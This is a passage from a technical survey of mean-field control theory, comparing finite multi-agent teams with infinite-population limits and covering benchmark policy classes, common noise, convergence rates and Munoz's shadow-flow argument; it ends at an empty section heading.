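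Their approximation theorem states that the optimal value for N agents converges to that of the infinite model, without giving a rate, and that an optimal policy for the infinite model is ε-optimal for large enough teams. Optimality here is relative to policies that all agents share. The theorem assumes that the set of policies is compact and that the N-agent rewards change continuously with the policy, uniformly in N. Both conditions hold if the graph's degrees and the numbers of states and actions are bounded, and policies use no information from beyond an agent's immediate neighbours. Such a policy is a finite table of probabilities for each step. A small change in the table can affect an agent's reward only through the random choices made within T hops of that agent, and the number of those choices does not grow with N.

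Schmidt and Cui also prove that after t of T steps, the value depends only on the distribution of (T − t)-hop neighbourhoods, so the Bellman equation requires less detail as the end approaches. This holds if policies use information from only one hop away.

Their theorem also states that an agent's optimal policy needs only the agent's own (T − t)-hop neighbourhood, which is false when policies may depend on more distant agents. Suppose the team consists of many separate chains A–B–C–D and acts for two steps. D starts with a random bit, and C copies it during the first step. At the second step, B receives a reward of 1 if A's choice from the first step matches C's bit. A should therefore choose D's bit, but D is three hops away. If A's policy can use only its two-hop neighbourhood, as in the theorem, A has to guess, which halves the expected reward. The proof misses this case because it covers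 only the information that determines the root's own reward, whereas a cooperating agent also has to consider its neighbours' rewards.

A further theorem bounds the loss from using only k-hop information by a quantity that shrinks exponentially in k. It assumes that αΔ² < 1, where Δ is the largest degree and α is the largest change, in total variation, that altering one agent's state can cause in the next-state distribution of that agent or a neighbour. If Δ is 5, α must be below 0.04, so an agent's next state can depend only very weakly on its current one. The SIR model violates this condition because recovered agents stay recovered. The proof also counts only the root's reward, so it has the same gap as the locality result.

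Schmidt and Cui compute with a graph neural network, which repeatedly combines each agent's data with that of its neighbours. After k rounds, an agent's output depends on its k-hop neighbourhood, so averaging the outputs over all agents gives an average over the neighbourhood distribution. Standard graph neural networks cannot distinguish some graphs, such as a ring of six agents and two separate triangles when all the agents are in the same state.

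The two experiments use variants of SIR in which agents can isolate themselves or get vaccinated. On a 20 × 20 grid, an infected agent passes on the infection along each link with probability 0.25 per step and recovers with probability 0.2. Infection costs 0.5 per step, or 2.5 on average over an infection, and vaccination costs 1. The 2025 method learned to vaccinate everyone. A policy that also took account of whether an agent had an infected neighbour vaccinated more selectively and had a lower total cost. Giving the controller the whole neighbourhood distribution brought no further improvement.

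The other experiment shows when that knowledge matters. Twenty separate triangles contain five infected agents, spread across either five triangles or four. The infection always spreads within a triangle, and nobody recovers. Vaccination carries a penalty of 50, infection carries none, and the team receives a large penalty if too many triangles have at least two infected agents. Schmidt and Cui set the limit at "more than 25 percent", but five triangles are exactly 25%, so the two cases differ only if the large penalty also applies at the limit. If it does, the team should vaccinate when five triangles are infected and do nothing when four are. Every agent has two neighbours and both cases start with five infected agents, so the mean fields for each degree are identical. The 2025 method had to use one compromise policy for both cases, while the graph neural network learned to distinguish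 them.

The convergence theorem does not cover this experiment because it assumes continuous rewards that depend on local neighbourhoods, while the penalty here depends on the whole team and jumps at a threshold. The policy is also suboptimal. In the scattered case it vaccinates all ten neighbours of infected agents, but protecting the two in a single triangle would avoid the penalty. A shared rule cannot single out one triangle when all five look the same.

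## Central coordination, local information and shared randomness

A theorem that compares MFC only with other shared rules does not account for losses like the one in Schmidt and Cui's triangle experiment, where a controller that could address agents individually would do better.

### Four benchmark classes

| Benchmark class | What an agent's action may depend on | Theorems that use it |
|---|---|---|
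| Central policies | Everyone's state, the agent's name, and random draws that agents share | Bayraktar and colleagues; Motte and Pham; Sanjari and colleagues |
| Separate decentralised policies | The agent's name and its own information | Hu and colleagues; *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations* |
| Shared policies that use the empirical distribution | The agent's own state and the empirical distribution | The 2020 theorem of Gu and colleagues |
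| Shared local policies | The agent's own state and the time | None of the main theorems |

The first class contains all the others, so a policy that is near-optimal against central policies is also near-optimal against the rest. The two middle classes overlap, but neither contains the other. In the balance problem, separate policies can send fifty named agents to each side. A shared policy that uses the empirical distribution can make the smaller group join the larger one in the gathering problem.

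Gu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study a class of policies between the last two. Each agent knows its own state and the share of the team in that state, as a driver knows how crowded their own road is but not how crowded other roads are. The paper defines the optimal value as the maximum over this class, so a central planner who sees how the whole team is distributed across states might do better.

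### Replacing an assignment with a random mixture

Suppose 600 of 1,000 warehouse robots are in one area, and the best central plan is to move exactly 240 of them. Under the corresponding MFC rule, each of the 600 moves with probability 0.4. The number that move has mean 240 and standard deviation 12, which is 1.2% of the team. With 100,000 robots in the same proportions, the standard deviation is 0.12% of the team. If rewards and transitions are Lipschitz, such small errors reduce the reward only slightly.

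The same replacement works for any assignment of actions to agents. Let h(x)(u) be the fraction of agents in state x to whom the planner assigns action u. An infinite population that starts from the team's distribution μᴺ and follows h earns exactly the same average reward at this step, because rewards depend only on the fractions. Its next distribution is Φ(μᴺ, h), which is also the mean of the team's next distribution. The team's actual next distribution differs from this mean by an expected l1 distance of at most √((|X| − 1)/N). The planner can therefore beat the infinite model only through the randomness in the next states. If the MFC value V is Lipschitz with constant L_V, summing this advantage over time gives

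V_N − V ≤ γL_V/(1 − γ) · √((|X| − 1)/N).

With γ = 0.9, L_V = 1, two states and 10,000 agents, the bound is 0.09. A shared coin toss doesn't help the planner further, because the bound holds for each assignment the toss could select.

When the agents draw their actions from h independently, the expected reward at that step changes by at most L_r√((|U| − 1)/N), and the next distribution has some extra sampling error. Motte and Pham make both comparisons. Their rate can be slower than 1/√N because they allow value functions that are not Lipschitz.

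Sanjari and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. Since the agents are interchangeable, a planner can shuffle their labels at random before applying any policy without changing the expected cost. After the shuffle, every agent has the same probability of taking each action, but their actions may still be correlated. In the balance problem, an even split of N agents gives any two agents' choices a correlation of −1/(N − 1), which is −1 for two agents and about −0.01 for a hundred.

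By de Finetti's theorem, the members of an infinite sequence with this symmetry are independent conditional on a common random quantity, which here is the mean field. The infinite population therefore has an optimal policy that all agents share and carry out with independent random draws. Sanjari and colleagues prove this without assuming that agents share a policy. They also show that the policy is near-optimal among all central policies for large finite teams, though their argument gives no convergence rate.

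Some teams can share a policy without losing performance. Sanjari and Yüksel (2019), in *Optimal Policies for Convex Symmetric Stochastic Dynamic Teams and their Mean-field Limit*, prove that convex teams of interchangeable agents with a finite horizon have symmetric optimal policies, even under decentralised information. In the balance problem, if each agent could split its effort between the two sides, everyone could choose 1/2 and the penalty would be zero for every N. The actual problem is not convex because each agent has to choose 0 or 1.

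### Policies that use only an agent's own state

Most shared policies still require the empirical distribution, which takes time to collect. In communication between vehicles, for example, the states may have changed before the data arrive. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *On the Near-Optimality of Local Policies in Large Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that a large team can do without it. The mean field follows a deterministic recursion, so an agent that knows the starting distribution and the transition rule can compute its whole path in advance. At time t the agent then follows

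π̃ₜ(x) = π*ₜ(x, μₜ),

where μₜ is the computed mean field, in place of the observed distribution μₜᴺ.

The theorem makes the usual boundedness and Lipschitz assumptions and requires γS_P < 1, with the same S_P as in the theorem on constrained problems. Then the value of π̃ is within a constant times (√|X| + √|U|)/√N of the value of the best shared Lipschitz policy that uses the empirical distribution. The proof works because π̃ and π* have the same value V in the infinite model, where the computed path is the true one. The team's loss is therefore at most the amount by which the value of its best policy exceeds V, plus the evaluation gap of π̃, and both terms are of order 1/√N.

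With the constants from the earlier numerical example, the bound is 1,085/√N, which becomes informative at about 26,500 agents. If rewards and transitions do not depend on the distribution of actions, a second theorem gives a bound without the term √|U|. This matters when agents have many actions. With a hundred actions instead of two, the first bound is about 4,390/√N and the second is 516/√N.

Mondal and colleagues describe their benchmark as the best over all policies, on the grounds that identical agents can share a policy without loss of generality. The balance problem shows that this is not true of finite teams. However, the stronger conclusion does follow if one takes V_N to be the best central value and writes

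V_N − J_N(π̃) = (V_N − V) + (V − J_N(π̃)).

Motte and Pham's theorem bounds the first difference. The second difference is the evaluation gap of a policy that does not depend on the empirical distribution, so its L_Π is zero however sharply π* changes. Local policies are therefore near-optimal even compared with a central planner, though the gap may shrink at Motte and Pham's slower rate.

Using the computed path can even make a bad policy perform much better. In the gathering problem, a team of 100 earned 1.3 with the policy of gathering only at an exact split. The computed path always has an exact split at that point, so everyone gathers under the local version and the team earns 7.72.

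But a local policy cannot correct chance deviations, which may keep growing without feedback, as in the earlier linear example.

Mondal and colleagues also compared π* and π̃ in simulations of firms that invest in product quality. The difference between the two policies' rewards shrank with more firms and grew with more quality levels. Since both policies come from the infinite model, this comparison doesn't show how far either is from the team's best policy.

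### When one shock hits everyone

Agents can compute the mean field in advance only if it is predictable. Suppose each server in a network runs version 0 or version 1 of a program. A supplier tosses one fair coin to decide which version to send out. Each server independently ends up with that version with probability 0.8 and the other version otherwise. Each server can then switch versions at a penalty of 1. After any switches, the team earns |2m − 1| per server, where m is the fraction of servers running version 1.

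Before any switching, m is close to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the coin. Its standard deviation is about 0.3 even in a very large network, because the coin affects all servers at once. If the servers know m, the 20% with the less common version switch, and the team earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The average of m over the two outcomes is 0.5, so servers can't use it to infer which version is more common. If each server knows only this average and its own version, the best rule is to stay put, which earns 0.6. Having everyone adopt version 0 would earn only 0.5. Local policies therefore earn at least 0.2 less than the team earns when servers know m, however large the network is.

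Announcing the result of the coin toss would remove the loss, because the servers' versions are independent once the result is known, and the mean field is then predictable. In general, agents who observe the history of common shocks can compute the current mean field from it. A small sample also works well here. If a monitor checks nine random servers and every server adopts the majority version among them, the team earns about 0.79.

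A policy that uses the actual empirical distribution can still be near-optimal under common noise. Motte and Pham prove their bound against central policies with common noise, using the same shocks in the finite and infinite systems. Their Lipschitz condition on the dynamics must hold for every value of the common shock. Mekkaoui and Pham also include common noise in their result for non-identical agents. One of their formulations includes each agent's fixed label in its state.

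### A global state that everyone observes

*Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2023) models shared randomness as a global state gₜ that every agent observes, such as the weather or a market price. Given the current states and actions, the agents' next local states are independent of one another and of the next global state. The agents share a policy, which each applies to its own state, the empirical distribution and gₜ.

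The usual proof bounds the expected distance between the team's distribution and the mean field. With common noise, this distance need not shrink as N grows. If the server network and its infinite model use separate coin tosses, the tosses differ half the time. When they differ, the two distributions are about 1.2 apart in l1 distance, so the expected distance is about 0.6 for large N, even though the two systems have the same expected reward.

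Mondal and colleagues compare expected rewards through a chain of mixed systems. In the k-th system, the N agents run for k steps, and the infinite model then continues from their current distribution and global state. The chain begins with the infinite model and ends with the real team, and neighbouring systems differ in only one step. Both systems start that step from the same situation, so afterwards their local distributions differ only by sampling error, and their global states have nearly the same probabilities. Adding up these small differences gives the total error.

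The bound on the evaluation gap is again of order (√|X| + √|U|)/√N, under the same condition γS_P < 1. It does not depend on the number of global states, but the theorem requires the probabilities of the next global state to be Lipschitz in the state and action distributions, with constant L_G. With L_G = 0.1 and the other constants as before, the bound is 625/√N, compared with 542/√N without a global state.

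A shared power supply illustrates this condition. If the supply stays up with probability m when a fraction m of the backup generators is on, then L_G = 1. If it instead fails whenever m is below one half, no finite L_G exists. Motte and Pham's condition excludes both cases, because a single random draw determines whether the supply fails, and for a fixed draw the outcome jumps at some value of m.

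The paper's simulation does not test the effect of shared randomness. Its global state is a price that depends only on the firms' average quality one step earlier, so the price is deterministic in the infinite model. This price rule also violates the Lipschitz condition, because two slightly different averages lead to two different prices with certainty, which puts the price distributions at an l1 distance of 2. The error still falls as the number of firms grows, presumably because the reward changes only slightly with the price.

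The theorem also leaves out correlation that does not come from a shock to the whole team. One example is the correlation between two ride-hailing vehicles whose pickup areas overlap, which Mondal and colleagues use to introduce the problem. They leave more general forms of correlation to future work.

### One signal for the whole population

A government usually sets one tax rate or retirement age for everyone, even if it knows a lot about individuals. *Limit theory for mean-field control problems with common noise adapted controls* (Bouchard and Tan, 2025) studies this kind of control in continuous time. In the finite problem, the planner sees every agent's state but must send the same signal to all of them. In the infinite model, the signal may depend only on the common noise. Information about individuals no longer helps the planner in the limit, because their separate noises average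 out and the planner cannot treat them differently.

The server network has a similar structure if the planner's signal is "use version 0" or "use version 1". A planner who sees every server picks the majority version, and one who knows only the coin picks the supplier's version. In a large network these two versions are almost always the same, and both planners earn 0.8. But in the balance problem, a single signal sends everyone to the same side, which gives a cost of 0.5 for every N. Convergence within this class therefore does not mean that the planner does well compared with central policies.

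Bouchard and Tan prove convergence in a general setting where the dynamics may depend on the past. When the planner controls only the drift (the average direction of movement), they also obtain a rate that depends on the Wasserstein distance between the empirical distribution and the true one. If, in addition, the dynamics depend only on the present, the running reward is strictly concave in the control, and the noise has constant strength, the error in the optimal value is of order 1/N.

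The limit problem uses only the common noise, but giving the planner full information in the finite problem allows ordinary dynamic programming to be applied there. Bouchard and Tan use this to approximate the control of a single partially observed system, with N simulated particles representing the part that the controller cannot see.

### A hidden state and private observations

Agents may also be unable to observe their shared state. Suppose many farms pump water from one aquifer, and each estimates the water level from its own well. *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations* covers such problems over a finite horizon T. Each agent remembers its own past signals and actions but does not see those of other agents. The agents influence the hidden state only through the distribution of their actions, and the costs depend only on that distribution and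 the hidden state.

The benchmark class lets each agent follow a different policy based on its own history. It excludes policies that use shared information, which can remain valuable in a team of any size. In the server network, each server's own version is a private signal of the supplier's coin toss. The best decentralised policies earn about 0.6 in a large network, so a policy that matches them is near-optimal relative to this class, even though policies using shared information would earn 0.8.

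Suppose the finite team's best policies are γ¹, …, γᴺ. In the infinite population, let each agent pick one of them uniformly at random at the start and follow it throughout. Each policy is then used by a fraction 1/N of the agents, as in the finite team. If the hidden state follows the same path in both systems, their action distributions differ only by a sampling error of order 1/√N. The infinite model can therefore match the team's best cost up to errors of this order.

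A single policy can replace the mixture if agents remember their own actions. For example, if half of the population always chooses 0 and the other half always chooses 1, the single policy is to toss a coin at the first step and repeat the result from then on. In general, an agent uses its history to calculate how likely it is to have been following each of the N policies, then averages their action probabilities using those likelihoods as weights. The infinite model therefore needs only one policy, although that policy may have to randomise over actions. If every agent in the finite team uses the optimal single policy, the policy gap is of order 1/√N.

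The constant in this bound grows with the horizon. Let K_f bound how strongly the next hidden state responds to the current one and to the actions, and let K_O bound how strongly the signals respond to the hidden state. For K_f < 1, the error bound grows by a factor of about 1 + K_O K_f/(1 − K_f) per step. With K_f = 0.5 and K_O = 1, it doubles each step. Going from five steps to ten makes the total bound 35 times as large, so keeping the same accuracy takes about 1,200 times as many agents. The bound grows quickly because an error in the hidden state affects every agent's signals, and the agents keep responding to those signals for the rest of the run.

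The published constants need correction. They give a bound of zero for any one-step problem, but in the balance problem, which has one step, the coin toss loses 0.040 with a hundred agents. The proof leaves out the sampling error in the first actions.

The proof also treats the agents' histories as independent given the path of the hidden state, which isn't true in general. For example, if the next hidden state is the fraction of agents who chose 1, their choices are dependent once that fraction is known. Pairing each agent with an imaginary copy that observes the hidden state of the infinite model avoids this problem, because no individual agent influences that state. With both corrections, the bound is still of order 1/√N.

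## How fast the gap can close

Most of the theorems so far give upper bounds, and the true gap may shrink much faster. Proving that a rate cannot be improved for a class of problems also requires a lower bound, given by an example in the class whose gap shrinks that slowly. For the value gap in continuous time, the known upper and lower bounds match or nearly match. The rate is 1/N for smooth convex costs and slows to N^(−1/d) for rougher costs when each agent's state has d ≥ 3 coordinates.

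### Agents that move in continuous space

In the standard continuous-time problem, agent i has a position Xⁱₜ in d-dimensional space and moves according to

dXⁱₜ = αⁱₜ dt + √2 dWⁱₜ.

Here αⁱₜ is the velocity that the controller chooses, and the Wⁱ are independent Brownian motions, the continuous-time version of random walks. Over a short time h, the noise moves an agent a distance of order √h. The team minimises

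E[ ∫₀ᵀ ( (1/N) Σᵢ L(Xⁱₜ, αⁱₜ) + F(μₜᴺ) ) dt + G(μ_Tᴺ) ],

where L is the cost of moving, often ½|α|², and F and G are costs that depend on the empirical distribution. Because the team now minimises, V_N and V denote the lowest expected costs of the N-agent problem and the infinite model. The benchmark class is that of central policies, so an agent's velocity may depend on everyone's position and past noise.

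In the infinite model, the population density m follows the Fokker–Planck equation

∂ₜm = Δm − div(mα).

The term Δm spreads the population out, as the noise does, and the other term moves it at the chosen velocities. Agents affect one another only through F and G. The model does not fit cars that slow each other down, for example, because the population of cars changes how each car moves.

Several of the results assume that F and G are Lipschitz in the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart positions are. If every agent moves by 0.01, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new empirical distributions is at most 0.01. The l1 distance between them is usually 2, its largest possible value, because no new position coincides with an old one.

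### The rate for smooth problems

Lacker's compactness proof covers this model but gives no rate. Germain, Pham and Warin later obtained a rate of 1/N for problems in which V is a smooth function of the population distribution. Cardaliaguet's *On the convergence rates for mean field control problems* (2024) gives a short derivation. Evaluating V at the team's empirical distribution gives a function of N positions that nearly solves the N-agent Bellman equation. Each agent makes up 1/N of the distribution, so its noise contributes a term of order 1/N, which the infinite model's equation already includes, and a term of order 1/N², which it does not. Over all N agents, the second terms add up to order 1/N. A comparison argument then shows that V and V_N differ by at most order 1/N.

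A one-dimensional example has an exact solution. All agents start at 1 and move for one unit of time at a cost of ½α², and the final cost is half the square of their average position. The infinite population moves to 1/2, which costs 1/8 for the movement and 1/8 at the end, so V = 0.25. For N agents, the lowest expected cost is

V_N = 1/4 + (ln 2)/N.

The value gap is therefore about 0.69/N, or 0.0069 for a hundred agents.

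V is smooth when F and G are smooth and convex. Without convexity, V can have a corner even if the costs are smooth, because two plans can be equally good. For instance, suppose the agents start at 0 and the final cost is half the squared distance from their average position to the nearer of two targets, at −1 and 1. The infinite population does equally well with either target, and V is again 0.25. The finite team can wait to see which way chance moves its average and then go to the target on that side, which lowers its optimal cost to about 0.25 − (ln 2)/N.

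Daudin, Delarue and Jackson proved in 2024 that the value gap is at most of order 1/√N for non-convex problems that are smooth enough. Cecchin, Daudin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quantitative convergence for mean field control with common noise* that the example showing this rate is optimal is degenerate, because its agents cannot steer. In a simple problem of this kind, agents start at 0 and are moved only by noise until time 1, with a final cost of −|X̄|, where X̄ is their average position. The cost is zero for the infinite population, while the expected cost for a team of N agents is −1.13/√N.

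Steering can make the gap much smaller. Suppose that moving costs ½α², there is no running cost F, and the final cost is g(X̄) for a smooth, bounded function g. If the agents' average position is x at the start, the lowest cost in one dimension is

V_N = −(2/N) ln E[ exp(−(N/2) g(x + √(2T/N) Z)) ],

where Z is a standard normal variable. Comparing this with V, the minimum over y of (y − x)²/(2T) + g(y), shows that the gap is at most of order (ln N)/N, whether or not g is convex. Cardaliaguet, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Sharp convergence rates for mean field control*, give 1/√N as the best global estimate for costs that depend only on the average position. For this family of examples, that estimate is too pessimistic.

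### Typical and worst starting points

The bounds above must hold for every starting distribution, including those from which two plans are equally good. But Cardaliaguet and colleagues show that, for smooth costs that need not be convex, the gap closes at the rate 1/N in the region of strong regularity. This region contains the starting times and distributions from which the infinite model has only one optimal path and that path is stable. Stability means, roughly, that no small change to the path satisfies the same optimality conditions to first order. In the example with two targets, the region excludes a population whose average is exactly 0 but includes one whose average is 0.1.

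The proof follows the finite team near the infinite model's optimal path. Call the set of distributions within distance r of this path a tube. If the team starts in a narrow tube, the probability that it leaves a wider one is at most of order N^(−γ), for some γ > 0. Inside the tube, V is smooth and the 1/N calculation applies. The value gap in the narrow tube is therefore at most

C/N + C·N^(−γ) × (the largest gap in the wider tube).

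Applying this to narrower and narrower tubes improves the rate each time. If γ were 0.2, five rounds would be enough to reach 1/N.

The region is open and dense, so every distribution outside it has others arbitrarily close by that lie inside. An open and dense set can still have low probability, so a given application is not necessarily likely to start inside the region. The constant C may also grow as the starting distribution approaches the region's edge. But a population that starts outside enters the region as soon as it follows an optimal path. Cardaliaguet explains that once the population has followed such a path for any length of time, the rest of the path is the unique optimal continuation and is stable. In the example with two targets, the tie disappears as soon as the population starts to move towards one of them.

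### The easy and the hard inequality

When the costs are only Lipschitz in the Wasserstein distance, the smooth calculation is unavailable. A bound on the value gap then needs two separate proofs, one for each of

V_N ≤ V + error and V ≤ V_N + error.

The literature calls the first inequality easy and the second hard. To prove the first, let each agent follow a near-optimal policy of the infinite model, using its own position and its own noise. The agents are then independent, and their empirical distribution differs from the population's only by sampling error. In the Wasserstein distance, the expected error of N independent samples is at most of order

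- 1/√N for d = 1,
- √(ln N)/√N for d = 2,
- N^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3.

Since the costs are Lipschitz, the extra cost is of the same order.

Proving the hard inequality requires showing that no central policy lets the finite team do much better than the infinite population. A central policy can make every agent respond to every other agent's noise, so the agents need not be independent and the law of large numbers does not apply. Cardaliaguet, Daudin and colleagues (2023), in *An algebraic convergence rate for the optimal control of McKean-Vlasov dynamics*, add that the team's best policy may change abruptly with the empirical distribution.

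If the agents had no individual noise, the infinite population could copy the team by placing a mass of 1/N at each agent's position and moving it with that agent. Cecchin and colleagues prove that V ≤ V_N then holds with no error. With individual noise, the infinite population cannot copy the team this way, because it has to spread out while the team remains a set of N points.

Comparing the two systems one short step at a time, as in discrete time, doesn't work either. After a step of length h, the infinite population consists of N clouds of width about √h, centered where the agents would be without noise. The team consists of one random point from each cloud. If the clouds are small compared with the spacing between agents, the Wasserstein distance between the team and the population is therefore also of order √h. Over T/h steps, the errors add up to order T/√h, which grows without limit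 as h shrinks. Most of these errors would cancel on average if V were smooth, but a Lipschitz V may have corners.

Cardaliaguet, Daudin and colleagues proved the first general bound of the form N^(−β). They divided the agents into groups with similar velocities and showed that each group behaves predictably. They left β unspecified and described it as "clearly not optimal". Daudin, Delarue and Jackson instead approximated V by smoother functions and obtained a rate of almost N^(−2/(3d+6)). They also assumed that the costs are semiconcave, which limits how sharply the costs can bend upwards. Cecchin and colleagues improved the exponent for d ≥ 7, to 1/(d+7) when d is even and 1/(d+6) when it is odd. For d = 10, this raises the exponent from 0.056 to 0.059.

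### The limit set by spacing

An example by Daudin, Delarue and Jackson shows that no proof could reach a better exponent than 1/d for d ≥ 3. *The optimal rate of convergence in mean field control* (Munoz, 2026) adapts it to a torus, a space that wraps around at its edges. All the agents start at the same point, and steering costs ½|α|². The final cost is the Wasserstein distance between the empirical distribution and the distribution that the noise alone would produce by time T. The infinite population reaches this target distribution without steering, so V = 0.

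The finite team consists of N points, whatever its policy. If we draw a ball of radius r around each point, we can choose r of order N^(−1/d) so that the balls together cover at most half of the space, because the volume of a ball is proportional to rᵈ. The uncovered half contains a fixed share of the target distribution, and all of that mass is at least r away from the nearest agent. The team's cost is therefore at least a constant times N^(−1/d), even if a controller places every agent individually.

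This cost penalises the team for any uneven coverage, down to the spacing between neighbouring agents. Many real costs depend only on a few averages, such as a fleet's average position or the share of vehicles in each district. The sampling error of such an average is of order 1/√N in any number of dimensions, so this obstacle does not arise.

### The shadow flow

Munoz proves the hard inequality with the rate N^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3, which matches this lower bound. The proof also covers d = 2 and does not require semiconcave costs. It assumes that the cost of movement is roughly quadratic in velocity and that every agent has independent noise of constant strength.

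A shadow flow, as Munoz calls it, is an infinite population built to follow one particular run of the finite team. It starts as N parts of mass 1/N, one at each agent's position. Each part moves with its agent's chosen velocity but spreads out smoothly instead of copying the agent's noise.

If the population were divided only once, a part would spread far beyond its agent, and much of its mass would follow velocities chosen for a different place. To prevent this, the construction divides the whole population again at short intervals of length h. Each time, it forms N parts of mass 1/N and assigns them to the agents so that the average distance between the mass and its agents is as small as possible. This relabels the mass without moving it. The infinite model does not include these labels, so the shadow flow is still a path that the infinite population could follow.

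The remaining differences come from two sources. Mass that is slightly away from its agent still receives the agent's velocity, and the shadow flow leaves out the agents' individual noise. To control both, Munoz blurs the two distributions over a distance √ε before comparing them. For d ≥ 3, the resulting error is at most of order

√ε + ε^(−(d−2)/4)/√N.

The first term is the error from blurring, and the second comes from the omitted noise. With ε = N^(−2/d), both are N^(−1/d). In three dimensions with a million agents, ε is 0.0001 and each term is 0.01. The error from the velocities does not worsen this rate, because spreading damps old differences fast enough to keep their total effect proportional to the distance.

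The shadow flow's movement cost is also close to the team's. At every point its velocity is a weighted average of the agents' velocities, and because L is convex, averaging velocities does not raise the cost. V can't exceed the cost of any path open to the infinite population, so it is at most the shadow flow's cost in every run. Taking expectations gives V ≤ V_N + C·N^(−1/d). The argument works for any bounded policy of the finite team, even if the agents are not independent or behave differently. Munoz also extends it to common noise, with a constant that does not depend on the noise's strength.

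### Why cooperation helps in one dimension

The easy inequality used independent agents, but a cooperating team can spread out more evenly than random samples. On an interval of length 1, a hundred evenly placed points are at Wasserstein distance 0.0025 from the uniform distribution, compared with about 0.031 for a hundred random points. For N points, the distance is of order 1/N if they are evenly placed and 1/√N if they are random.

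Agents with noise must steer against it to keep perfect spacing, which adds to their movement cost. Munoz shows that the best compromise gives a value gap with exponent 4/7, between 1/2 and 1. The unevenness in the team's spread can be written as a sum of waves. Short waves die out quickly by themselves, since agents need to drift only a short distance to fill the gaps, so the team needs to act only on the K longest ones. The proof of the hard inequality gives the shadow flow an extra velocity that makes it copy these waves. The extra movement cost is of order K³/N, and the remaining mismatch is of order 1/√(NK). The two are equal when K = N^(1/7), and both are then N^(−4/7). With ten million agents, K is 10 and both terms are 0.0001, whereas 1/√N is about 0.0003.

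The extra velocity depends on future noise, so no real controller could apply it. But the proof treats each run separately, and within a single run the shadow flow is one fixed path for the infinite population.

The easy inequality also needs a new proof at this rate, since independent agents only achieve 1/√N. Munoz draws the starting arrangement from a distribution that favours even spacing, with a parameter ς controlling how strongly, then steers the agents so that each keeps its rank in the moving population. The typical unevenness is (Nς)^(−1/3), and the cost of maintaining the spacing is of order (ς/N)² times a logarithm. The two balance when ς is about N^(5/7), again giving N^(−4/7) apart from a factor of (ln N)^(1/7). A lower-bound example shows that the exponent 4/7 is optimal. Munoz conjectures that one can remove the logarithmic factor.

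Cooperation does not improve the exponent when d ≥ 2. For d ≥ 3, random samples already do as well as optimally placed points, up to a constant factor. For d = 2, they are worse only by a factor of √(ln N), and noise creates new unevenness faster than the agents can remove it without excessive control effort.

The table gives the rates for a million agents, with every constant set to 1 and the factor of (ln N)^(1/7) for d = 1 left out.

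| d | Best placed points | Independent samples | Upper bound of Daudin, Delarue and Jackson | Optimal rate for the value gap | Increase in N needed to halve the optimal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.046 | 0.00037 | 3.4 times |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0037 | 0.10 | 0.0037 | 4.4 times |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 8 times |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 1,024 times |

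On a ten-dimensional torus with sides of length 1, two random points are typically about 0.9 apart, so an error of 0.25 with a million agents is still large.

### Finite state spaces

The exponent does not fall in this way when each agent has finitely many states. *Finite state N-agent and mean field control problems* (Cecchin, 2020) proves a rate of 1/√N for the value gap in continuous time, over a finite horizon and without assuming convexity. Kolokoltsov had earlier obtained the same order. If the costs are convex, Cecchin shows that V is smooth and that the team's optimal paths converge to the infinite model's unique optimal path at an explicit rate. The gathering problem is a discrete-time example in which the value gap is exactly of order 1/√N.

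The number of states affects the constant in the convergence rate through the sampling error, so a hundred times as many states can require about a hundred times as many agents to reach the same gap.

Dividing a continuous state space into cells makes the problem finite, but the dependence on dimension remains. In three dimensions, cells of width 0.01 divide the unit cube into a million states. A team of a million agents then has an average of one agent per cell, and the finite-state bound is useless. With ten coordinates, even four cells per side give 4¹⁰ states, or about a million. The 1/√N rate is informative only if the grid stays coarse as the team grows, which leaves the error from the grid itself.

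### From a rate to a particular team

The table sets the constants to 1, but the true constants may be much larger. In Munoz's theorem, the constant depends on the dimension, the horizon T, the movement costs and the Lipschitz constants of F and G. It comes partly from an inequality of the form

f(t) ≤ a + c ∫₀ᵗ f(s)/√(t − s) ds,

where f(t) is the expected distance between the team and its shadow flow, and a is the error that enters from blurring and noise. The largest f that satisfies this inequality is about 46a at t = 1 if c = 1, and about 1,070a at t = 2. As in discrete time, a correct rate can therefore come with a bound that is far too large for a long horizon.

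The designer also needs a bound on the policy gap. For d ≥ 2, the two inequalities give a bound of the order shown in the table, because the proof of the easy inequality has N independent agents follow the infinite model's policy.

In one dimension, the policy gap can be larger than the value gap. In one example, agents on a circle have a steering cost of ½α² and a running cost equal to the Wasserstein distance between their distribution and the uniform one. An infinite population that starts evenly spread stays that way without steering, so its optimal policy is not to steer. A finite team that follows this policy becomes randomly uneven, which gives it a cost of order 1/√N. A team that coordinates can reduce its cost to order N^(−4/7), apart from the logarithmic factor. The policy gap is therefore of order 1/√N.

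The policy gap also depends on what the agents observe. In the first example, where the final cost is half the square of the average position, the infinite population moves at a constant velocity of −1/2. If N agents do the same, their expected cost is 1/4 + 1/N, compared with an optimum of 1/4 + 0.69/N, so the policy gap is 0.31/N. If they instead observe their average position X̄ and move at velocity −X̄/(2 − t), which equals −1/2 along the infinite population's path, they achieve the optimum exactly.

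*Sharp convergence rates for mean field control* shows that, in the region of strong regularity and for smooth enough costs, the optimal velocities in the N-agent and mean-field models differ by at most C/N at the same empirical distribution. *Approximately optimal distributed controls for high-dimensional stochastic systems with pairwise interaction* proves a bound of order 1/√N on the loss, relative to full information, when each agent's policy uses only its own position. This theorem requires convex costs and applies to the best policies of this type, which may differ from those the mean-field model gives.

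## Learned policies and what experiments show

The bounds so far assume that the designer already has the optimal MFC policy. In practice an algorithm learns a policy π̂ from data or simulation, and it can only search among the policies that its grid or neural network can represent. Let π_c be the best policy in that class, judged in the infinite model. The team's total loss is then

V_N − J_N(π̂) = (V_N − V) + (V − J(π_c)) + (J(π_c) − J(π̂)) + (J(π̂) − J_N(π̂)).

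The terms are, in order, the value gap, the limit of the policy class, the learning error, and the evaluation gap of the learned policy. A larger team reduces only the value gap and the evaluation gap, while more training reduces only the learning error. A richer policy class reduces the second term but usually makes learning harder.

### Kernel Q-learning

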